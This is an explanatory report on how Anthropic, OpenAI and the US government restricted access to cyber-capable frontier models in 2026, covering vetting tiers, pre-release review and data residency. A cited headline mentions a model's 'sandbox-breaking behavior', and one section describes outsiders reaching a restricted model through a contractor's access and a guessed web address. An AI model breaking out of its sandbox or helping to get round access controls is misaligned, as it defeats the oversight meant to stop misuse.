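# Trusted-partner access to frontier AI models and data-residency requirements

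## Why access to the most capable AI models is restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, these include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which write software, analyse documents and work through long research problems. Since April 2026, the companies that build frontier models have often offered the strongest versions first, or only, to users the company or the US government has approved. Separate laws and contract terms govern where a customer's data, the model and the computers that run it may be located. A bank in Frankfurt that wants the best model may therefore need both approval to use it and a way to run it where the bank has to keep its data.

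### Using a model without holding it

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and running the model to answer a request (inference) uses them without changing them. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose files anyone can download.

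Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their strongest models. Customers use the models through a website or connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request goes to a data centre, where the model runs, and the answer comes back to the customer. Cloud companies sell access in the same way. Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the same day that approved customers could use it through Amazon's cloud. They could send it code to examine without receiving the weights.

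A developer that runs its model as a service can check who is asking, watch for misuse, refuse some requests and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model from everyone, which would be impossible if people had already downloaded the weights. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a US government order.

### Why finding flaws helps both sides

Developers now use that control mainly because of hacking. All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash the program or take over the machine. People search for vulnerabilities in the same way whether they plan to report them to the maintainers for repair or to write an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability to break in.

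Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement for Mythos Preview, reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. The maintainers have fixed all of these, but someone who found them first and didn't report them could have used them in attacks.

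Anthropic attributes these skills to the model's general ability at coding and reasoning, which makes them hard to leave out of a good programming model. Requests are also hard to filter, because a maintainer and an attacker could use the same words. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the technique behind the government's June order essentially consisted of asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic described the technique to show that the worry was overblown, and perhaps it was, but an attacker could make the same request. Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic found that its models could predict how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

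Defenders benefit from a head start because an attacker can use a flaw the day it is discovered, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. If defenders have the model first, they can do some of this before attackers have anything comparable. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's case that the software industry needed time to prepare.

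### Restricted and general versions

Developers release models in stages to try to provide the head start without permanently withholding the model from everyone else. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about fifty organisations through Project Glasswing while it worked on safeguards for a public version, Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted the speed of the release, which came less than three months after the company had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

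Anthropic has since kept the name Mythos for the restricted version and Fable for the general one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. The difference is that classifiers, which are separate AI systems, examine requests to Fable and pass the risky ones to a less capable model. Approved Mythos users work with some of those safeguards removed. Most Fable customers lose little by this. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's early data showed the safeguards intervening in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The safeguards mainly affect security professionals and biologists, whose ordinary work resembles the misuse that the classifiers are meant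 to stop.

OpenAI's counterparts are GPT-6 Astra, its general model, and GPT-6 Cyber, a version with extra training for finding and testing vulnerabilities. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI would start with a small number of approved customers because the model could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", the top level on the company's own scale, up from "High" for the previous version. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that the model helped write working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown.

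It is much less clear how long a head start lasts. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that open-weight models have closed much of the gap on cyber tests, though closed models remain the most skilled at exploitation. It also describes a late-2025 case in which a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, using a commercially available model and its own supporting software. Restricting the newest model would not have stopped that operation. RUSI also notes that some observers saw the Mythos launch as a publicity stunt, since exclusivity is also useful marketing. Security seems a sound reason to delay wider access by months, but a weak reason to exclude others permanently.

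### Where the idea came from

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It published smaller versions before the full one so that people could assess the effects between releases. RUSI treats this as the precedent for 2026. The comparison is limited because each GPT-2 release gave users weights that they could alter and pass on.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory on the distinction between a model as information, a file that people can copy, and a model as a tool, which a developer can let people use for certain purposes while keeping the file. Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, argued that sharing selected information works badly for technology with both good and bad uses, because the recipient learns either too little to use it or enough to misuse it. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft released without the last piece of code needed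 to produce text because its makers worried about offensive output. Users could find substitutes for that code online.

According to Shevlane, structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what, and can set different tiers of access. Controls on modification and reproduction keep users from escaping the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy. Both are far easier to maintain when the model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can also change the rules later if a capability turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API to approved users for approved applications. He conceded that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial.

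This is mostly a theory of keeping people out. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whom developers should be letting in. It complained that they decided on access by looking at a capability's worst uses, without checking whether important defenders could safely have it. The proposed remedy, "differential access", means shaping access to AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The report sets out a range of approaches according to risk:

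- "Promote Access", for lower-risk capabilities: release widely, even as open weights, and help defenders to adopt them.
- "Manage Access", for the middle: vet users and give them different permissions. In the report's sample scheme, makers of operating systems and security products get nearly everything, smaller security firms and researchers get a partial version, and everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.
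- "Deny by Default", for the highest risks: admit only a few defenders, with strict vetting and constant monitoring.

The report suggests placing a model on this range using a scale from the UK AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5.

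Anthropic's April launch looks a lot like Deny by Default, and the three-tier programme it opened to security teams in October looks like Manage Access. The report's warnings also apply to them. If defenders lack a capability that a hostile state has built or stolen, the report calls the result an "offensive overhang". Tiers can also widen existing gaps, because water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets with little money or expertise to win a place. As a partial answer, the report proposes favouring suppliers whose fixes reach everyone who uses their software. That helps a hospital whose software supplier has access, but does little for one running old or unusual systems.

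### Who decides who is trusted

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies. He replied, among other things, that giving everyone the weights lets them use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the standards. The US government did step in during 2026, though in a less orderly way than he had in mind, and "trusted" came to cover several decisions by different people. A "trusted partner" is an organisation or country approved to use a model that others cannot yet use, and the term is unclear unless the approver is named.

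The company that develops a model often decides who can use it. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI picks the users of GPT-6 Cyber from customers it has already vetted for security work. Each company's decision covers only its own models, so an applicant rejected by one developer can try another.

The US government sometimes helps decide who gets access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group at the administration's request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the flagship would go only to customers the administration had approved. The Reuters account in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* makes the slightly weaker claim that OpenAI had shared its partners' details with the authorities. In the same article, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,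 objected to "the government picking the customers", which suggests that the government was not merely notified. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was meant to standardise such reviews. It invites developers to show the government any "covered frontier model" before release, meaning one that officials judge to exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, described some details of the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the finished version was still unpublished.

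An exemption from an export ban is different again because it lifts a prohibition. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export-control law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so such a ban can apply to a foreign engineer working in San Francisco. Under the ban, a foreign user needs the government's permission even if the company wants to provide access. That permission only removes the legal obstacle, and the company may still refuse.

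The US government can block access that an American company has approved, as it did with the EU in June. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos early that month after weeks of negotiation, and the export directive blocked it days later. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that a Commission spokesperson said on 1 July that the EU had access to a rival model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, in the meantime.

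RUSI's main complaint is about accountability, specifically who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what those left out can do about it. A company's criteria may be vague, but applicants cannot read a classified threshold at all.

### Where the data, the computing and the weights are

Approval to use a model does not determine where the customer's data is stored or processed. Data residency is a commitment or requirement to store specified data, and sometimes to process it, in a named place. Data localisation is a legal requirement to keep data in a country or a legal restriction on transferring it abroad. Data retention is how long a provider keeps prompts, outputs and logs, wherever they are stored. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists separate terms for location and retention. A customer can pay 10% more to have inference run only in the United States. By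 default, Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days for safety monitoring, with an exception for eligible customers. Paying for US processing does not shorten this period.

A model can run only on machines that have its weights, so a customer who insists on processing data in its own country is in effect asking the developer to send a copy of the weights there. The developer may refuse for fear of theft, and a government that controls exports may block the transfer.

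Location also does not determine who may use the model. The first GPT-5.6 partners were all based in the United States, but The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reported that their employees overseas could use it too. The June directive, by contrast, shut out foreigners inside the country. Keeping data at home is also not enough for digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or organisation to control the technology it depends on, including whether someone abroad can switch it off. For example, a customer with every file stored in Frankfurt would still have lost access to Fable 5 in June.

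### Chronology, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing partners.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary review before release.
- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from everyone.
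- Mid-June: A "trusted partners" scheme for allied countries comes up at the G7 summit in France.
- 26 June: The government lets a small group of US organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at its request.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 4 August: White House officials meet technology companies about the review framework, which they finalise that month.
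- September: The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty over the government's "trusted partner" programme.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access.
- 5 November: OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement introduces the model for vetted security teams.
- 9 November: Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to approved applicants.
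- 3 December: Officials and six AI companies set dates for internal safety controls, with no access terms among them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

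## How AI companies select and supervise restricted users

In April 2026, Anthropic itself chose who could use its restricted model, while OpenAI let security workers apply and checked their identities. By the autumn, both companies ran similar application schemes with several levels of access. Google is both a customer and a seller in Anthropic's scheme. It was a launch partner in Project Glasswing, and its cloud service offers all three of Anthropic's current access tiers.

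### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched the project with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and also gave access to Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and to test their own systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for this, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could.

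Press reports differ on the size of Project Glasswing after its expansion. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports about 50 initial partners and about 150 new ones, for a total of about 200 if every new partner met the company's security requirements. The often-repeated figure of "more than 15 countries" covers only the new group. Some of the confusion probably comes from reports like Digital Today's, which described an expansion "to 150 organisations".

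Anthropic chose the new group's members based on how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group included power, water and healthcare organisations, and many suppliers whose software other organisations depend on. This is a sensible way to allocate a small number of places, and it matches the advice in *Asymmetry by Design* to favour such suppliers. But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, which is too many to select by hand.

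### Applying for access

Since 6 October, security teams have applied through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers. Glasswing members move into the top one.

Defense Access, the lowest tier, covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Organisations and individuals can apply, including independent researchers and volunteer maintainers. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says its contractor Persona collects and holds the images. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that their staff use multi-factor login. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

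Anthropic's Red Team Access is for organisations that do penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Anthropic asks for evidence that they already do this work. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. All applicants must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic aims to review applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews.

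Specialized Access is for tests on systems like power grids, flight software and the networks that banks use to pay each other. An applicant has to show that it is allowed to test such systems and explain what it can't do under the Red Team tier. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target date for finishing the review.

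Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as moving away from limiting what models can do and towards checking who uses them. In April, OpenAI planned to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when Glasswing had about 50 members. In August it reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

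Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to be 18 or over, pay for a plan, prove their identity and log in with a physical security key, a small device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. Existing users had until 1 October to get one. Red is for organisations, which need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Neither passing the checks nor signing a commercial contract guarantees access. OpenAI also considers how far an applicant can "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to prove or dispute.

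Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's vetting to the "know your customer" checks in which banks identify customers, learn what their normal activity looks like, and watch the risky ones more closely. The comparison also fits OpenAI's scheme, but Anthropic and OpenAI mostly write their own rules, whereas legislators and regulators set the rules for banks. Anthropic's list of accepted evidence partly addresses RUSI's complaint about unpublished criteria, because a rejected firm can see what it lacks. The firm can apply again after seven days.

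### What approval unlocks

Separate software screens requests, but a model's own training can also make it refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the separate software for GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time, but left the trained refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, was trained further to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the previous specialist model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue therefore barely helps offensive testers, but it does help people whose defensive work kept triggering the filters, a common complaint according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted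 new model* (2026).

The specialist models refuse less often than the general ones, but they aren't always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but worse on a test that involved finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI thinks the model's reports were sometimes too short.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses at three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack for a published flaw, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to test it on. When the next request was to run the attack against a live internet address, the trusted-access version declined and GPT-5.5-Cyber built the tool. Nothing in that request showed that the user owned the target, so at the top level OpenAI relies heavily on having already vetted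 the user.

Anthropic's tiers relax only cyber safeguards, so a security researcher gets no extra help with biology. Every tier bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, and physical damage.

The table compares the main terms, which for the current schemes are those of early December 2026.

| Programme or tier | Who gets in | Main checks | What it unlocks |
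|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing (from April) | About 200 organisations that Anthropic chose | Anthropic's security requirements | Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Evidence of security work, background checks, controlled devices | Authorised penetration testing and exploit writing |
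| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity and account checks, security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on several general models, though generally not the newest |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
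| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | Another approval and a check of the security set-up | OpenAI's newest specialist model |

### Supervision and removal

Both companies continue to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic's automated systems flag suspicious activity, and its staff can review the flags by default, so most members have to let Anthropic retain their traffic. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this human review. For now, Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they already have an exemption from retention, so its reviewers have less to examine for those customers.

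OpenAI makes the customer do some of the supervising. Its contract terms forbid customers to share their login details and require them to report suspected misuse immediately. A customer that breaks the terms must cover the cost of resulting claims against OpenAI, without the usual limit on its liability. OpenAI says the relaxed safeguards are off by default. An administrator turns them on for particular people or projects, and programmers using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from an approved internet address.

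Security firms raise a harder problem because they work for clients. With separate approval from Anthropic for that service, a firm's staff can use the model on clients' behalf. Clients can't send requests to the model and may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products whose customers can't direct the model, but it doesn't yet allow products that let customers use the model directly. OpenAI bars resale and customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval and sends firms that want to do either to a separate partner programme.

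Anthropic and OpenAI can both remove users quickly. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A customer that exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary for safety or for its business. Its addendum for trusted users mentions no notice period or appeal. Quick removal helps stop attackers, but it is a concern for legitimate security teams that have built their work around the model.

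### What early access has achieved

The best-known evidence for a head start is Anthropic's 22 May report that its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in about a month, mostly in their own software. Anthropic did not give a total for how many the partners had fixed. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high or critical.

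Anthropic gave more detail about a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75.

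It was still early, as software makers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws of every severity reported as of May, with 97 fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 fixes. The fixed share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known fix had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

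In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger on behalf of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. The ledger listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Timing may explain some of that gap, because Anthropic publishes details only after the disclosure period ends. Garrity also reported that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of all findings, but that figure is a bit unfair because it includes thousands that no human had yet checked or reported. The gap in severity ratings is harder to explain away. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

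Firefox provides stronger evidence for early access, because there is a count of fixes and an earlier result to compare it with. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older public model. The comparison isn't a controlled test, because the code had changed and Mozilla may have looked harder the second time.

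In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and objects to Anthropic withholding the details. A fair test would give two equally skilled teams the same code, time and budget, one with the restricted model and one with a public model. Anthropic's update includes no such test, so it doesn't rule out his view. Anthropic partly agrees about finding flaws, since it says that many public models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Its stronger claim is about exploiting them. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

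Companies can also fix many vulnerabilities with public models. In three weeks, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities through a product called Claude Security. Anthropic attributes this to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. If so, having people ready to make repairs matters at least as much as having the newest model.

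Evidence on whether early access prevented attacks would be even more useful. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found evidence that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same rate as for flaws in general. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that Glasswing's findings had led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack. Perhaps defenders fixed the flaws in time, or attackers never wanted most of them. Comparing attacks on Glasswing members with attacks on similar non-members would help distinguish these explanations.

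### How quickly rivals catch up

The case for a head start weakens if everyone else soon has a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. But OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, a month after Mythos Preview, and The Decoder described the two as roughly equal on tests of cyberattacks. OpenAI said the specialist model wasn't meant to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5, which had come out two weeks earlier. A public model therefore already had something close to the restricted capability, though its refusals limited what users could do with it.

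Defenders of staged access can reply that the head start continues after a rival arrives if the rival also vets users, as OpenAI did. That argument holds as long as the leading companies all keep their weights private and their safeguards work, but it fails once someone releases a comparable open-weight model, because users can retrain it to stop refusing requests. RUSI found that open-weight models have closed much of the gap on cyber tests, which suggests that such a release may come soon.

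They can also reply that a few months are enough to do useful work. Anthropic reports that serious bugs take two weeks to patch on average, so a company with its own engineers could fix many before rivals caught up, though volunteer maintainers with a long queue could not. Waiting is also risky because other defenders keep finding the same flaws independently, and attackers probably can too. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck describes one that another security firm, AISLE, had found and helped to fix first.

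This makes the head start look worthwhile for large software companies but much less so for open-source projects, unless they get more help with repairs. In hindsight, Anthropic's original budget of up to $100 million for running the model and $4 million for open-source security groups looks lopsided. The company seems to have reached a similar view, since it said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

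### When access leaks

Vetting an organisation doesn't guarantee that only its approved staff will use the model. A group of outsiders who shared information about unreleased models in a private online chat got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg investigation that The Next Web summarised. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group got in by using this member's access and guessing the model's web address. They were still using the model when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later. They reportedly hadn't used it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating.

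The usual argument is that a leaked login does less harm than leaked weights because Anthropic can close the account. The current rules would also make a similar leak harder. Anthropic's two higher tiers require company accounts, controlled devices and phishing-resistant login, and they cap the number of users. OpenAI's security keys and approved internet addresses have much the same effect.

These measures are good at keeping out strangers with a stolen password. They do less to stop an approved employee who misuses the model, or an intruder whose requests are hard for monitors to distinguish from everyday security work. The risk also grows with the number of organisations admitted, since each brings its own staff and contractors. A company that wants to help more defenders has to accept some of that risk, and OpenAI has said it thinks accepting it is worthwhile.

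## How the US pre-release review creates trusted partners

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own rules for vetting users, but since June 2026 the US government has also had a say in who gets the newest models. In Executive Order 14409, President Trump told several agencies to set up a pre-release review of powerful models and a way to choose the "trusted partners" who would get them early. The order is public, but the framework that officials wrote to carry it out is not, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

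### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to produce a test and a procedure. The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and defence officials. "Determination" could mean setting the threshold, judging a particular model against it, or both.

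The law firm Ropes & Gray called it significant that an intelligence agency is in charge of evaluating commercial products, a job that could have gone to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet them, and can't comment on them as companies usually can when the government drafts a standard.

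The procedure is voluntary and has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the partners who will have early access, with the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure.

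Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can then have the model to themselves, so a developer could follow the procedure exactly and still keep the public waiting for much longer than a month.

The draft that Trump declined to sign in May had a 90-day period. According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, the investor and White House adviser David Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. He also said officials had agreed to review only models with a big jump in cyber capability, such as Mythos. CyberScoop considered the final order much weaker than the draft. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* thought that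 almost nothing else had changed and that the order laid the groundwork for licensing.

On paper, the order rules out licensing, since nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The legal site Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order doesn't invoke one. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company left off the partner list can't sue based on the order alone.

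The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified the opposite risk, that a voluntary scheme would do too little. The scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short to find problems.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of this procedure before the government had finished designing it. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch on 26 June, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect that the government would approve each customer or that the release would start with only about 20 companies.

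Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold (2026) cited a source who said OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. She also quoted a memo, first reported by The Information, in which Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

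OpenAI's own tests were less alarming. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, along with some of the building blocks of an attack. It did not build a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI rated it below the "Critical" level. OpenAI said it released GPT-5.6 in phases partly because benchmarks can't capture every way of using a model. The government's benchmark wasn't due until August, so officials must have used some other standard in June, which they haven't published.

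OpenAI objected publicly but complied. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners. It also said that cooperating was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. Altman then negotiated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a "green light" from the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported that the broad release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

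The sequence matched the order quite closely, with about a month of government access, then access for selected partners, then for everyone else. But different people were in charge, since the order gives the key decision to the NSA director and only a consulting role to the two offices that made the request. The order also describes choosing partners as a collaboration, which is hard to reconcile with customer-by-customer approval.

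In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) noted that the episode left the basic timing rules undefined, and nobody outside knew when the 30 days started, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when the time ran out. De Mooy proposed that developers should be free to release a model once the period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would have helped OpenAI, which had to wait until officials were satisfied.

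### The August framework

Officials went over the framework with companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies among those present. She described the document as a draft, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that it was complete. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the White House said it had met the deadline.

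The main sources for the framework's contents are two Axios articles, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* and *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. No named official has confirmed these details, and many come from people who were briefed on the meetings and may not work for the government.

| Reported detail | Who reported it, and on what basis |
|---|---|
| The White House will not publish the framework | Axios, from three unnamed people; the White House declined to comment |
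| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Axios, from several unnamed people briefed on the meetings |
| It leaves out open-weight models | Axios, from unnamed people; Dahlkamp and colleagues reported this separately |
| During the review, models stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs | Axios, from unnamed people |
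| Officials from several offices carry out the review | Axios, from unnamed people |
| Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for release | Axios, from people familiar with the discussions |

The storage rules address the Congressional Research Service's July warning that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems would attract hackers. Axios' account doesn't make clear whether the limits apply to government employees, the developer's employees, or both.

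The framework's definition of a covered model seems broader than the order's because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, whereas the order's threshold concerns cyber capability. According to Axios, the framework doesn't clearly define either those risks or "state-of-the-art". The definition also seems narrower in one way, because it leaves out open-weight models, which the order doesn't exempt. Leaving them out of a partner scheme makes some sense because nobody can choose their users, but the government could still test them before release, when testing would be most useful.

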